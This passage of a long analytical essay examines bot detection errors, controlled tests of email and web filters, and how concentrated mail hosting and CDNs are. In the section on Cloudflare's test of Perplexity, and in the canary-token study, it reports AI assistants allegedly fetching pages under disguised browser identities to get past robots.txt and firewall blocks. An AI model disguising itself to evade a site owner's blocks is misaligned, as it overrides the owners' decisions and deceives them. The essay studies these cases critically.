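CDNs face the problem of shared addresses on a larger scale. Mobile networks and providers with too few addresses use carrier-grade NAT, which puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single address. The subscribers can't opt out and usually don't know about it. Much of the world's address supply went to North America and Europe decades ago, so carrier-grade NAT is most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia.

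In *One IP address, many users*, published by Cloudflare on 29 October 2025, the company's researchers Giotsas and Fayed set out to measure how this affects people. They gathered about 200,000 addresses known to be behind carrier-grade NAT, 180,000 belonging to virtual private networks and proxies, and nearly 900,000 with a single subscriber. They trained a classifier on the differences in traffic between these groups, and it sorted new addresses correctly 98 per cent of the time.

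Cloudflare's bot detection labelled a median of 4.8 per cent of requests from shared carrier-grade addresses as automated, against 4.7 per cent from unshared addresses. The averages were further apart, at 7 per cent and 13.1 per cent, because some unshared addresses carry only bot traffic. On average, a larger share of the traffic from shared addresses was human, yet these addresses were three times as likely to hit rate limits, the rules by which websites slow or refuse a visitor who makes too many requests.

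Suppose a site's owner, assuming one visitor per address, allows each address 100 requests a minute. A household that loads three pages a minute, at ten requests a page, makes 30 requests a minute and stays well below the limit. Twenty such households sharing one address make 600 requests a minute and exceed the limit, although nobody has done anything unusual.

A higher rate of abuse probably doesn't explain the gap, since the bot share was lower. Giotsas and Fayed attribute the gap to legitimate users caught by customers' rules, but they give only the ratio. If sites limited one ordinary address in 10,000, three times that rate would still be a small problem. If they limited one in 50, many people in Lagos or Manila would be refused every day. The researchers also conclude that bot detection itself is free of this bias, but their test shows only that the two groups receive similar scores,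 not how many people in either group Cloudflare scored wrongly.

An assistant that runs on its owner's phone or laptop uses the owner's connection, so these limits apply to it too. It may reach them sooner, because software can open pages faster than a person. A signature under Web Bot Auth would let the site tell the assistant's requests from the neighbours', if the site checks signatures before counting requests by address.

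### What companies publish about agents

Cloudflare publishes a lot about the scale of its bot detection, but Lee and Elmore give no error rate for the 206 million evaluations they counted in a day, which come to about 2,800 for each site using Precursor. If one evaluation in a thousand were wrong, there would be about 206,000 errors a day across the network but fewer than three on the average site. A site owner would be unlikely to notice so few, and only Cloudflare is in a position to count them across all sites.

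The company's other figures have the same gap. Its researchers published the accuracy of a classifier that helps prevent errors by recognising shared addresses, but not the proportion of rate-limited visitors who were legitimate. Google's engineers likewise gave figures for Gmail's accuracy and for the harm from a policy Google hadn't adopted, but not for the proportion of honest new mail senders that Gmail turns away.

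There are good reasons for some of this reticence. A filter's operator usually doesn't know whether a visitor it refused was legitimate. Attackers could also use an error rate broken down by type of visitor to find the filter's weakest spot. And the rate may change quickly. Lee and Elmore announced a detection model called Adaptive Intelligence that keeps adjusting itself to new traffic, whereas earlier models came out in numbered versions. A rate measured in March might be badly wrong by May, so Cloudflare would have to keep measuring.

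Agents also make it harder to decide what counts as a mistake. If Cloudflare's system classifies the assistant shopping for a folding table as a card thief, that is an ordinary false positive. If the system correctly recognises it as an agent and refuses it because the shop's owner wants no agents, there is no error. But if the owner has never opened the settings page and would have welcomed the sale, the logs still record the refusal as correct, because the system identified the visitor and applied the rule in force. A company could therefore eliminate its detection errors and still turn away customers the shops wanted.

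Sessions that a shopper hands over to an assistant at the checkout are even harder to judge. Precursor might correctly detect that the cursor had stopped moving like a human's, and the shop would still lose a sale by acting on it. Lee and Elmore also say that owners need to know the purpose of such a session to avoid blocking activity they want. One of the tools they planned would put legitimate agents in a queue instead of refusing them, so a misjudgement would delay the purchase by minutes instead of preventing it.

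Signed requests could supply what the email studies lacked, a group of visitors who can be identified without relying on the filter. Cloudflare could take agents that sign every request and have clean records, run its detection system on their traffic without using the signatures, and count how often it would have blocked or challenged them. It could report separate results for agents in their first month and those with a year of history. The sample would be skewed towards operators careful enough to sign and would leave out people wrongly taken for bots, but it would still give a false positive rate for newcomers on the same network that admits or blocks them.

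## What controlled tests of filters and bots have found

A filter's log shows what it decided, but readers have to guess whether the decision was right. In a controlled test, the tester creates one side of the exchange and so knows the right decision in advance. For example, a tester who opens a mailbox and signs it up for a newsletter can count every copy in the spam folder as a false positive.

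The tester can also change one thing at a time. If a site serves a page to a browser and, seconds later, refuses it to the same browser calling itself an AI agent, the name almost certainly caused the refusal. The drawback is that these test setups are artificial. A filter that learns from its users may treat a mailbox that nobody reads differently from a real one.

### Campaign mail in the 2020 election

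One test of mail filters became a political issue. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to mail from 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections (Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 candidates for the Senate and 156 for the House). The accounts received 318,108 messages between July and November of that year.

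The researchers left 22 accounts at each provider untouched. In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 per cent of Republican mail and 8.2 per cent of Democratic mail to spam. Outlook sent most mail from both parties to spam, 95.8 per cent for Democrats and 75.4 per cent for Republicans. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats. Results were very similar across the accounts at each provider, and the invented age, sex and ethnicity of the account owners made no difference.

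Republican and Democratic campaigns don't send the same messages, so the gap might reflect what they wrote. The researchers couldn't have both parties send identical emails, so they paired each message from the worse-treated party with a similar one from the other. In one comparison they matched messages on features such as length, capital letters, links and images, and in six others on the vocabulary of topics such as fundraising. The gap at Gmail shrank in some comparisons but stayed above 40 points in all seven.

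A second set of accounts tested what users can do about it. Four accounts at each provider opened every message, four regularly moved everything in the inbox to spam, and four did the reverse. Opening the mail changed almost nothing. At Gmail, moving it changed a great deal:

| What the Gmail account did | Republican mail in spam | Democratic mail in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
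| Moved inbox mail to spam, five times | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved spam to the inbox, five times | 5.3% | 0% |

Four accounts is a small sample, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance. Gmail evidently gives great weight to what users do with their mail. When Outlook users moved messages out of spam, its spam rates fell by only 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans. Even after these corrections, Outlook users would still have missed most of the mail they had asked for.

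This part of the study is a true experiment because the researchers decided what each account did. The comparison between parties is observational, because the campaigns chose what to send, how often and to whom, and those choices affect reputation. Suppose campaigns from two parties each send the same text to 100,000 Gmail users. One writes only to people who signed up and gets 50 spam reports, while the other writes to a purchased list and gets 500. A filter that learns from complaints will treat the second campaign's mail worse everywhere, including in a test account that did sign up, even though nobody programmed the filter to consider party.

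Iqbal and colleagues raise this possibility and say they have no reason to believe that the providers meant to influence voters. Their matching could not rule it out, because it covered the messages but not the reputation of the domains that sent them. They also left out the sending addresses, reasoning that both parties used large, reputable mailing companies. The opposite leanings of Outlook and Yahoo make a common political motive hard to believe, but they are weak evidence about any one company.

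Google, which the Republican National Committee later sued over its filtering, denies that Gmail considers political affiliation and says its filters reflect what users do with their mail. The marking experiment supports the claim about users, but it doesn't explain the results from accounts whose owners had done nothing. Only Google could show which signals produced the 67.6 per cent. Without them, an outsider can't tell a biased rule from a fair rule applied to badly run mailing lists, though the effect on the campaigns was the same either way.

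### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 the gatekeeper Cloudflare published a planted test of Perplexity, the AI search company. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nothing public pointed to. The company disallowed all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity answered with details of their content.

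According to Corral and colleagues, when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, a second visitor appeared that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac. It came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched addresses and networks as Cloudflare blocked it. Cloudflare fingerprinted this visitor using machine learning and network signals, and found it on tens of thousands of other domains, making 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler.

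Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT for comparison. ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When the testers removed the robots.txt rule and served a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again, and no disguised crawler followed. The comparison shows that a working AI assistant can obey a site's restrictions, and it makes a fault in the test sites less likely.

Perplexity replied within days in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), which argues about both the facts and the rules. The company claims that the 3 to 6 million requests came from unrelated customers of Browserbase, a remote-browser company that Cloudflare had confused with Perplexity. It puts its own use of Browserbase at under 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5 per cent of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. It also complains that Cloudflare hid its method and declined to answer questions. Dataconomy's *Cloudflare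 accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025) reported that a Perplexity spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said its screenshots "show that no content was accessed".

The Browserbase argument is a serious objection to the daily total, which depends entirely on the fingerprint. If many companies' agents rent the same remote browsers, a fingerprint taken from one may match them all. The argument is a weaker objection to the test-domain results, because hardly anyone else knew the domains existed. A visitor who arrived just after a question about them probably came because of the question. A total of 45,000 requests a day could still include a few disguised visits to a test site. *Agents or Bots?* does not explain how Perplexity could have described pages on the test sites, and Dwyer's denial directly contradicts Cloudflare's account. Cloudflare could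 narrow the dispute by publishing the sites' complete logs alongside Perplexity's answers.

Perplexity argues that it wasn't crawling, because its assistant fetches a page only when a person asks about it, uses the page to answer, and does not store it or train on it. It notes that Google also lets user-triggered fetches override robots.txt. In its view, blocking such assistants leads to a "two-tiered internet", where access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a person's tools. This is a reasonable position on robots.txt, which was written with crawlers in mind. But the customers who complained had also blocked Perplexity-User, the fetcher that acts for people, by name. An assistant that hides its identity to get around such a block overrides the site owner's decision, even if it has good reasons.

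Cloudflare designed this test, interpreted the result and imposed the penalty. It removed Perplexity from the Verified list and added the disguised visitor's fingerprint to its ready-made rule against AI crawlers, which even free-plan customers can use. Its post describes no outside review and no hearing for Perplexity, which was itself a Cloudflare customer. Cloudflare had also begun selling site owners control over AI crawlers only a month earlier. The finding may still be correct, and the ChatGPT comparison supports it. But if Cloudflare was wrong to attribute the disguised visitor to Perplexity, no one else could have corrected the error before the penalty took effect.

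It is possible to test independently which scrapers supply a chatbot's information. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every visitor a slightly different version. One scraper might get a page saying that Alice comes from New York, and another a page saying that she comes from Los Angeles. Two months later the researchers asked 18 production chatbots about Alice. If a chatbot said she came from Los Angeles, its information had come through the second scraper, regardless of how that scraper identified itself.

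A chatbot might produce one such detail by chance, so the researchers ignored any match based on a single detail from a single site. Each detail had at least 4,761 possible values, so two chance matches to the same scraper are very unlikely.

Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots use the disguise Cloudflare described, fetching pages under the names of ordinary browsers, and some rotate through several names. They also found that chatbots often repeat text that only a search engine's crawler had received. In those cases, blocking the chatbot's own crawler achieves little, because the chatbot reads the search engine's copy. Once a search engine had indexed a site, adding a robots.txt ban or even taking the site offline mostly failed to keep its content out of chatbots' answers. Cloudflare's use of unindexed domains was therefore a sound precaution.

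### Tor users as an early parallel

People faced this kind of refusal long before AI agents did. Tor hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through three machines run by volunteers, so a website sees only the address of the last one, the exit. The list of exits is public, and hundreds of unrelated users may share each one.

Khattak, Fifield and colleagues (2016), in *Do You See What I See?*, fetched the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through each of about 900 Tor exits and compared the replies with those to an ordinary connection in Berkeley. Of these sites, 3.67 per cent refused Tor users or made them solve a puzzle. About 20 sites blocked more than half the exits, and about 60 blocked fewer than a quarter. Google never refused its home page but refused searches from between 23 and 40 per cent of the exits, which a test of home pages alone would have missed.

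The uneven pattern suggests two causes. Khattak and colleagues distinguish sites that ban Tor outright from sites whose automatic defences react to abuse from one exit by penalising everyone else using it. In the Bentham's Gaze blog post *"Do you see what I see?" ask Tor users*, the team named Cloudflare and Akamai as the dominant blockers and warned that one such company's policy can spread to thousands of client websites.

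A year later, Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, found discrimination on 20 per cent of front-page loads at the 500 most popular sites. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, which was a share of sites. They also showed that the earlier study's simpler crawler had missed some blocking, and they found still more when their own crawler tried to search or log in.

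Singh and colleagues also ran ten exits themselves and set some of them to refuse the kinds of traffic that abusers favour. Blocklists listed these exits just as readily as the others. Of the commercial blocklists they examined, 7 per cent added exits soon after the exits joined the network, before any abuse could have explained the listing. Operators could not get a better record on those lists by behaving well, because the lists included machines simply for being exits.

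Most Tor users had done nothing to deserve this, but how many is disputed. Cloudflare once reported that 94 per cent of requests from Tor were malicious, and the Tor Project questioned whether that figure included every request from any exit that had ever sent a malicious one. Agents on shared cloud servers are in a similar position, except that an agent's operator can now sign its requests.

### The same browser under different names

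*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, October 2026) is the most careful test of how sites treat AI agents. Chen, Chen and Karray visited the 10,000 most popular domains with software that changed only the name in its user agent between visits. They fetched each page three times as Chrome and, in between, under 15 other identities in random order, all within a minute or two. They counted refusals only at the 4,705 sites where all three Chrome visits succeeded. One of the Chrome visits served as a control to show how often sites fail by chance.

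| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (control) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 27.8% |

About one in five popular sites turned away a program that identified itself as ChatGPT's fetcher but served the same program when it identified itself as Chrome. Four or five days later, 98.6 per cent of the refusals of visitors using AI names recurred. The blocking also mattered to users, because when the researchers gave language models the block pages and asked about the sites, nearly all the answers differed materially from those based on the real pages.

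These figures don't measure wrongful blocking, because the researchers' software was only posing as ChatGPT and sites that blocked it made no mistake. Sites blocked a fake Googlebot about as often.

To separate the effect of a bot's name from that of proof of its identity, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher, Claude-User, which sends its requests from published addresses, to request 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. It retrieved 77 per cent of them. It did not fetch another 14 per cent because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked it on 2 per cent. If other sites behave as these pages did, the real Claude-User would fail on roughly 4 per cent of popular sites, compared with 17.7 per cent for the imitation.

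The unknown research bot more closely resembles an honest newcomer because it made no false claim. Overall, sites refused it far less often than they refused bots claiming famous names, contrary to the expectation that strangers fare worst. But the rates differed widely between two CDNs. Behind Akamai, 32 per cent of sites refused the unknown bot and 45 per cent refused the supposed ChatGPT-User. Behind Cloudflare, the figures were 0.9 and 27 per cent.

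Akamai's defences apparently act against bots in general, while Cloudflare's rules target AI names. The 0.9 per cent is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's practice of blocking unverified bots by default. Perhaps few site owners have those tools switched on, or an unfamiliar name with Chrome's network fingerprint doesn't trigger them. Either way, a newcomer's chance of access depended heavily on which of the two companies protected the site. Together they served 49 per cent of the sites and accounted for 75 per cent of the refusals of AI names.

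It is harder to say who decided on those refusals. For the AI fetchers, 88 per cent of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid them. The owners may have blocked AI agents in their CDN's settings or kept the default, and the block page looks the same in both cases.

The test also measures how much access an unverified agent loses by identifying itself. When software that had been refused under an AI name called itself Chrome instead, 61 per cent of the refusals disappeared on a university network and 69 per cent on a home connection. An operator that can't prove its identity therefore has good reason to hide it, which may help to explain the disguises that Seiden and colleagues found.

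The gap narrows on less popular sites. Among domains ranked from 10,000 to one million, between 7.8 and 10.9 per cent refused the assistants' fetchers, while about a fifth refused the training crawlers. The researchers visited only public pages and avoided logins, shopping baskets and site searches, where Khattak's and Singh's teams had met extra obstacles. The assistant in the earlier folding-table example would need the pages they avoided.

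### Signed agents and the missing test

Chen and colleagues could not test signatures, because signing as OpenAI or Anthropic requires the company's private key. Anthropic's fetcher differed from their imitation in both its address and its software. The fetcher's success therefore shows that sites respond to proof of identity, but not how well they respond to Web Bot Auth in particular.

In August 2026, one developer reportedly probed 300 sites under signed and unsigned identities. The cited results cover content, such as a handful of sites that kept separate copies of pages for machines, but not refusals. Other experiments comparing how sites treat signed agents, unsigned agents and people are very hard to find, a year and a half after Cloudflare proposed the signing standard.

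Such a test would need four visitors with the same browser on the same kind of connection: a person, a new agent that gives an honest but unfamiliar name and doesn't sign its requests, the same agent signing with a key that no registry lists, and the same agent signing with a key that Cloudflare has Verified. If sites admit the person and refuse the unsigned agent, they are refusing agents as such. If they admit the agent once it signs, proof of identity is enough, and a newcomer can supply that for free. If they admit it only once Cloudflare has approved the key, the difference in access between the last two visitors directly measures the gatekeeper's power.

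The test wouldn't need an enormous sample. Suppose 5.7 per cent of sites refuse the unsigned agent, the same share that refused the unknown research bot, and signing lowers that to 3.7 per cent. Out of 2,000 sites, 114 would refuse the unsigned agent and 74 the signed one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 or less, so a gap of 40 would be convincing. Sites behind Akamai would provide a check, because Cloudflare's approval shouldn't help there.

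The agent should try to search, log in and fill a basket as well as read the home page, and it should return every week for several months to see whether sites treat it better once it has a clean record. The results would still cover only agents that choose to identify themselves. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, points out that many don't, so voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth don't cover them. Sites have to detect those agents themselves, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) calls it unclear whether their traffic differs observably from that of people and ordinary bots.

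Outsiders could set up three of the four visitors without anyone's permission. The Verified visitor needs Cloudflare's approval or the help of an operator that already has it, and Cloudflare could give the test agent special treatment if it knew which one it was. The testers would also have to ask a sample of site owners whether they wanted agents to visit, because some refusals would reflect only a default setting.

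## How concentrated mail hosting and bot filtering are

The harm from blocking errors depends on how many receivers there are and how large the biggest are. Economists usually measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, ten equal firms score 1,000, and a thousand equal firms score 10. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. One firm with 30 per cent of a market adds 900 points, while thirty firms with 1 per cent each add 30 in total.

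The US Department of Justice uses the index in antitrust cases. According to *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a market is competitive under the department's guidelines if it scores below 1,000, moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800, and highly concentrated above 1,800. Some papers still use older cut-offs of 1,500 and 2,500, and many write the index as a fraction, so that 0.18 means 1,800.

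### Who receives mail for the world's domains

Anyone can count mail hosts, because domains that accept mail publish MX records. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) followed 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from June 2017 to June 2021. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin classified about 659,000 domains from a newer top-million list as of 18 July 2026. In *State of Email DNS 2026*, Rob (2026) covered 30.3 million domains, popular or not, in May 2026.

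| Count | Google | Microsoft | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, 2016 | not given | not given | 44.6% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Rob, May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | not given |

Both series show self-hosting declining steeply, but at very different levels. Liu and colleagues found about 8 per cent of their domains self-hosting in 2021, and Berezin found 22 per cent five years later. The higher figure does not mean that self-hosting grew in between.

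Most of the gap probably comes from the method each count uses to identify self-hosters. Berezin compares the name in the MX record with about 310 patterns for known providers, but names can mislead. For instance, the domain gsipartners.com lists mailhost.gsipartners.com as its mail server, which looks like its own machine. When Liu and colleagues connected to it, they found a Google IP address, a greeting that gave the name mx.google.com, and Google's certificate. They therefore relied first on certificates, then on the server's greeting, and on the MX name only if both failed. In a hand-checked sample of 200 .com domains with distinct MX names, names alone identified the right host 40 per cent of the time. The full method was right at least 97 per cent of the time in every sample.

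This error is common because many web hosting companies name a customer's mail server after the customer's domain by default. Berezin acknowledges that customers of the filtering companies Mimecast and Proofpoint similarly look like self-hosters if they use their own server names.

The samples differ too. Liu and colleagues kept only domains that stayed popular for four years, which favours established organisations, whereas a single day's top million includes many small sites. But small sites seldom run their own mail servers. In a separate random sample of 580,537 .com domains, Liu and colleagues found only 1,836 self-hosters (0.3 per cent). A broader sample should therefore have lowered Berezin's figure, so the naming problem is the more likely explanation. That problem also means that part of the fall since 2016 may come from people leaving a small web host for Google rather than shutting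 down their own machines. Berezin's source list also changed in 2022, which makes the long-term comparison less reliable.

The estimated rates of decline are more consistent. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that self-hosting shrank by about 9 per cent of its remaining size each year, and Berezin's imply about 7 per cent.

Google's apparent fall from 28.5 to 21.8 per cent has a similar cause, since the two figures describe different sets of domains. The comments under Berezin's article are a better guide to the trend. A researcher who had studied popular domains in late 2019 recalled there that about a quarter of them pointed to Google or Microsoft for mail. Berezin's 2026 figure for the two companies is 38.6 per cent, which implies a gain of about two percentage points a year, although he counts only a domain's first-choice mail server and the older study counted any of its mail servers.

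Berezin works for Live Direct Marketing, which, according to his Product Hunt listing, sells a service that delivers unsolicited business email. The firm's customers have to get past Google's and Microsoft's filters, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many domains the two companies serve. He also publishes the server names he can't match so that others can correct him.

### A low score on the usual index

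The HHI for the July 2026 figures starts with the three named providers:

`21.8² + 16.8² + 1.9² = 475 + 282 + 4 = 761`

The third-largest host is Proofpoint, with 1.9 per cent of domains. Each self-hoster counts as its own tiny provider, so together they add almost nothing to the index. The remaining 37.1 per cent of domains use other hosts, none larger than Proofpoint. Those domains would add the most to the index, about 70 points, if they were split among about 19.5 firms of Proofpoint's size. The total is therefore at most about 830. If every supposed self-hoster were really a customer of a firm that size, the total would be at most about 875.

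By the usual standard, mail hosting is a competitive market. The same calculation gives an index of about 970 for Liu and colleagues' popular domains in 2021 and about 300 for Rob's 30 million domains. Of the domains these researchers counted, only .gov domains exceed the Justice Department's first threshold, with an index of about 1,220 in 2021, when Microsoft received mail for 32.1 per cent of them.

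National figures look more concentrated. Seijsener's *From Diversity to Dominance* (2025) examined all the domains under five European country codes and found that the five largest hosts served 70.1 per cent of mail domains in Estonia, 66.0 per cent in France and 61.0 per cent in Sweden, but only 42.3 per cent in Switzerland and 29.1 per cent in Slovakia. A local company led in each country, but Microsoft's total across the five grew from just over 300,000 domains in 2022 to 420,000 in 2025. Google and Microsoft are more dominant in Brazil, where Liu and colleagues found that 65 per cent of popular .br domains used one of the two.

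### What the index leaves out

These counts weight all domains equally, so gmail.com, which serves a very large number of people, has the same weight as a domain with four mailboxes. Rob suggests that Google and Microsoft dominate the large business accounts, where most mailboxes are, while many small sites use whatever mail service came with their web hosting.

Visits to webmail sites give a rough idea of how concentrated mail hosting is. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024), a study of social networks that run on many independent servers, cites traffic estimates from the company SimilarWeb. Microsoft's live.com had 2.19 billion visits a month, or 44.8 per cent of SimilarWeb's email category, and Russia's mail.ru had 25.9 per cent. SimilarWeb left out Gmail because it runs on a subdomain, mail.google.com, which had 10.88 billion visits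 a month. Adding Gmail gives it about 69 per cent of visits, Microsoft 14 per cent and mail.ru 8 per cent, and raises the HHI, a measure of market concentration, to about 5,000.

That figure is surely too high, because it omits other webmail services on subdomains and everyone who reads mail in an app, and it counts a person who checks Gmail ten times a day ten times. But the gap between 830 and 5,000 shows that the domain count is a poor measure of where people read their mail. The EU's thresholds for a legal "gatekeeper" are based on user numbers instead. Gmail and Outlook.com both met them, though the European Commission decided not to designate either.

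In *Who is "really" running email?*, Toorop used a measure closer to traffic, the number of mail look-ups that passed through Quad9, a public DNS service. More than half of the queries came from the Netherlands and Germany. Outlook's servers accounted for 14.6 per cent of these look-ups, domains that pointed to their own servers for 14.4, Google's servers for 11.1 and Yahoo's for 7.8. In France, Sweden and Slovakia, a European host had the most domains, but Outlook's servers accounted for the most look-ups.

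Counting look-ups also has faults. A mail server that writes to Gmail users all day can reuse one answer until it expires, so look-up counts understate the biggest destinations. Some look-ups also precede spam. The servers at h-email.net receive mail for unused domains that their owners have parked with an advertising company. Hardly anyone has reason to write to such domains, yet these servers drew 3.8 per cent of look-ups, though Rob found them on only 1.2 per cent of domains.

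The HHI would have a second weakness even if every mailbox were counted correctly. It is meant to show whether customers have somewhere else to go. A business that dislikes Google's filtering can move its mail to another host, but a stranger writing to that business has to go through whichever host it chose, so the sender faces a monopoly for each recipient.

Suppose a small firm writes to ten businesses picked at random from Berezin's list. The chance that at least one uses Google is 1 − 0.782¹⁰, or 91 per cent, and the chance that at least one uses Google or Microsoft is 99 per cent. A firm with even a handful of correspondents therefore has to satisfy at least one of the two, although the market counts as competitive by the index. Their standards aren't independent either, since they adopted nearly identical rules for bulk senders within fifteen months of each other.

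MX records also show only where mail is first delivered. Proofpoint and Mimecast filter mail and then pass it to the customer's actual mail host. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) gives the example of zoom.us, whose MX records point to Proofpoint. Google's servers accept mail for the domain's postmaster, and the domain's SPF record authorises Google to send mail for it, so Google probably hosts the mailboxes. An index based on MX records counts only Proofpoint for zoom.us, although mail to Zoom may have to pass both companies' filters.

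### Whether reputation caused the move

Small senders could be giving up their own servers because large receivers distrust them. If so, reputation systems are helping to create the concentration that makes their mistakes so harmful. According to the Fediverse study, blocking by large providers "may contribute" to concentration, but the study doesn't measure the effect. Berezin describes a spiral in which each operator who gives up leaves the remaining ones more exposed to filters tuned for the big two.

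APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023), like Nottingham, attributes the move away from self-hosting to the workload, citing the growing volume of mail as well as the burden of fighting spam. If this explanation is right, self-hosters would give up even if Gmail accepted every message they sent.

The counts can't settle the matter, because MX records show who receives a domain's mail, while a bad reputation affects the mail it sends. An owner whose messages Gmail refuses can pay a relay service to send them and keep receiving mail on their own server. They would need another reason to move their mailboxes too, even if only the convenience of having one supplier.

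Some of the moves had little to do with reputation. Google and Microsoft sell mailboxes together with documents, calendars and storage, so a company that buys the office software gets the mail with it. Liu and colleagues found that most of the .gov domains that left Google between late 2019 and mid-2021 went to Microsoft, though neither company's servers have trouble getting mail delivered. They also found that GoDaddy and United Internet, two large web hosts, were losing share among .com domains. Any customers who left those hosts were leaving professionally run mail servers, not self-hosted ones.

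Of the domains in Liu and colleagues' popular set that stopped hosting their own mail, more than a quarter moved to Google or Microsoft, more than moved to all the other hosts in the top 100 combined. The rest moved to smaller companies or no longer had a mail server that responded. An owner who only wanted a better reputation with receiving mail servers could have picked any well-run host, as many did, and the strong position of local companies in Seijsener's five countries suggests that this works well enough for most domains. Reputation may therefore explain why people stop running a server, but it doesn't explain why they prefer Google's and Microsoft's office suites.

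It is unclear from the timing whether the sender rules that Google and Yahoo imposed in 2024 reduced self-hosting, which was already falling between 2017 and 2021. Berezin reports a drop of half a percentage point in the 30 days before his July 2026 snapshot, almost three times the average pace since 2016. That would be consistent with the rules speeding up the decline, but it covers only one month, and a correction to his list of patterns could produce a change of that size.

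The DNS archives would allow a better test, because a researcher could use SPF and MX records to find when each self-hoster first authorised an outside sender and when it moved its mailboxes. If reputation were the main cause, many domains would outsource sending first and keep their own MX records for a while, and the number doing so would jump after February 2024. If office software were the cause, both records would usually change together. Berezin collects both every day but has so far reported them separately.

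Until someone does this, the most reasonable reading is that spam, including the difficulty of getting past other people's spam filters, pushes owners off their own servers, and that bundled software determines where a large share of them end up.

### Cloudflare's share of the web

Cloudflare is sixteenth on Rob's list of mail hosts, with 0.57 per cent of domains, because of its free forwarding service. Its share of the web is far larger. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, from July 2026, puts it at nearly 20 per cent of the internet, and *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* puts it at more than 20 per cent of the web. Neither figure comes with a definition of what was counted, but about a fifth of websites is a fair summary.

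Its share of the CDN market must be larger than its share of all sites, because the market excludes sites that use no CDN. A fifth of all sites would be 40 per cent of the market if half of all sites used a CDN, and 80 per cent if a quarter did.

For an agent, a provider's share of the sites people visit matters more. Akiwate and colleagues studied the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries in May 2023, which cover roughly 70 to 80 per cent of web traffic. They assigned each site to the company whose network answered for it, because that company can refuse a request. A site behind a CDN therefore counted as the CDN's, even if its own server was elsewhere. Cloudflare and Amazon were the largest providers worldwide, but concentration varied widely between countries. In Thailand one provider answered for 60 per cent of the top sites, which alone puts the HHI at 3,600 or more. In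 Iran no provider had more than 14 per cent, so the HHI can't exceed about 1,400.

The test of agent names by Chen, Chen and Karray provides a newer figure. Cloudflare and Akamai together served 49 per cent of the popular sites that answered. Their shares alone produce an HHI of at least 1,200, the value if the two firms are equal in size. Bot filtering on popular sites is thus more concentrated than mail hosting by domain, and an agent is in the same position as a mail sender. If it visits ten randomly chosen sites and a fifth of all sites are behind Cloudflare, it has an 89 per cent chance of meeting Cloudflare at least once.

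Sites behind Cloudflare don't necessarily refuse unknown bots, and in the same test, sites behind Akamai refused one far more often. A company's market share indicates how much harm a bad policy could do. But a smaller company with a stricter policy can shut out more newcomers, and concentration indexes don't measure that effect.

### Where agents' tools are hosted

Agents also use tools, such as calendars, databases and payment services, that other companies run. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic developed for connecting AI systems to outside data and software. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 tool servers listed in two public directories and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The HHI was 0.736, or 7,360 points,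 about four times the level at which the Justice Department calls a market highly concentrated.

The sample is small and lopsided. Sohail drew 150 of the 179 addresses from Smithery, which both lists and hosts tool servers, and the other 29 from the official MCP directory. All 56 of the Smithery servers he reached were under a single Smithery web address, so the results largely reflect one hosting company's choice of network. Sohail warns that the mix of directories inflates Smithery's share. The paper is from 2026, but it gives June 2025 as the measurement date, which is a long time ago for a protocol this new.

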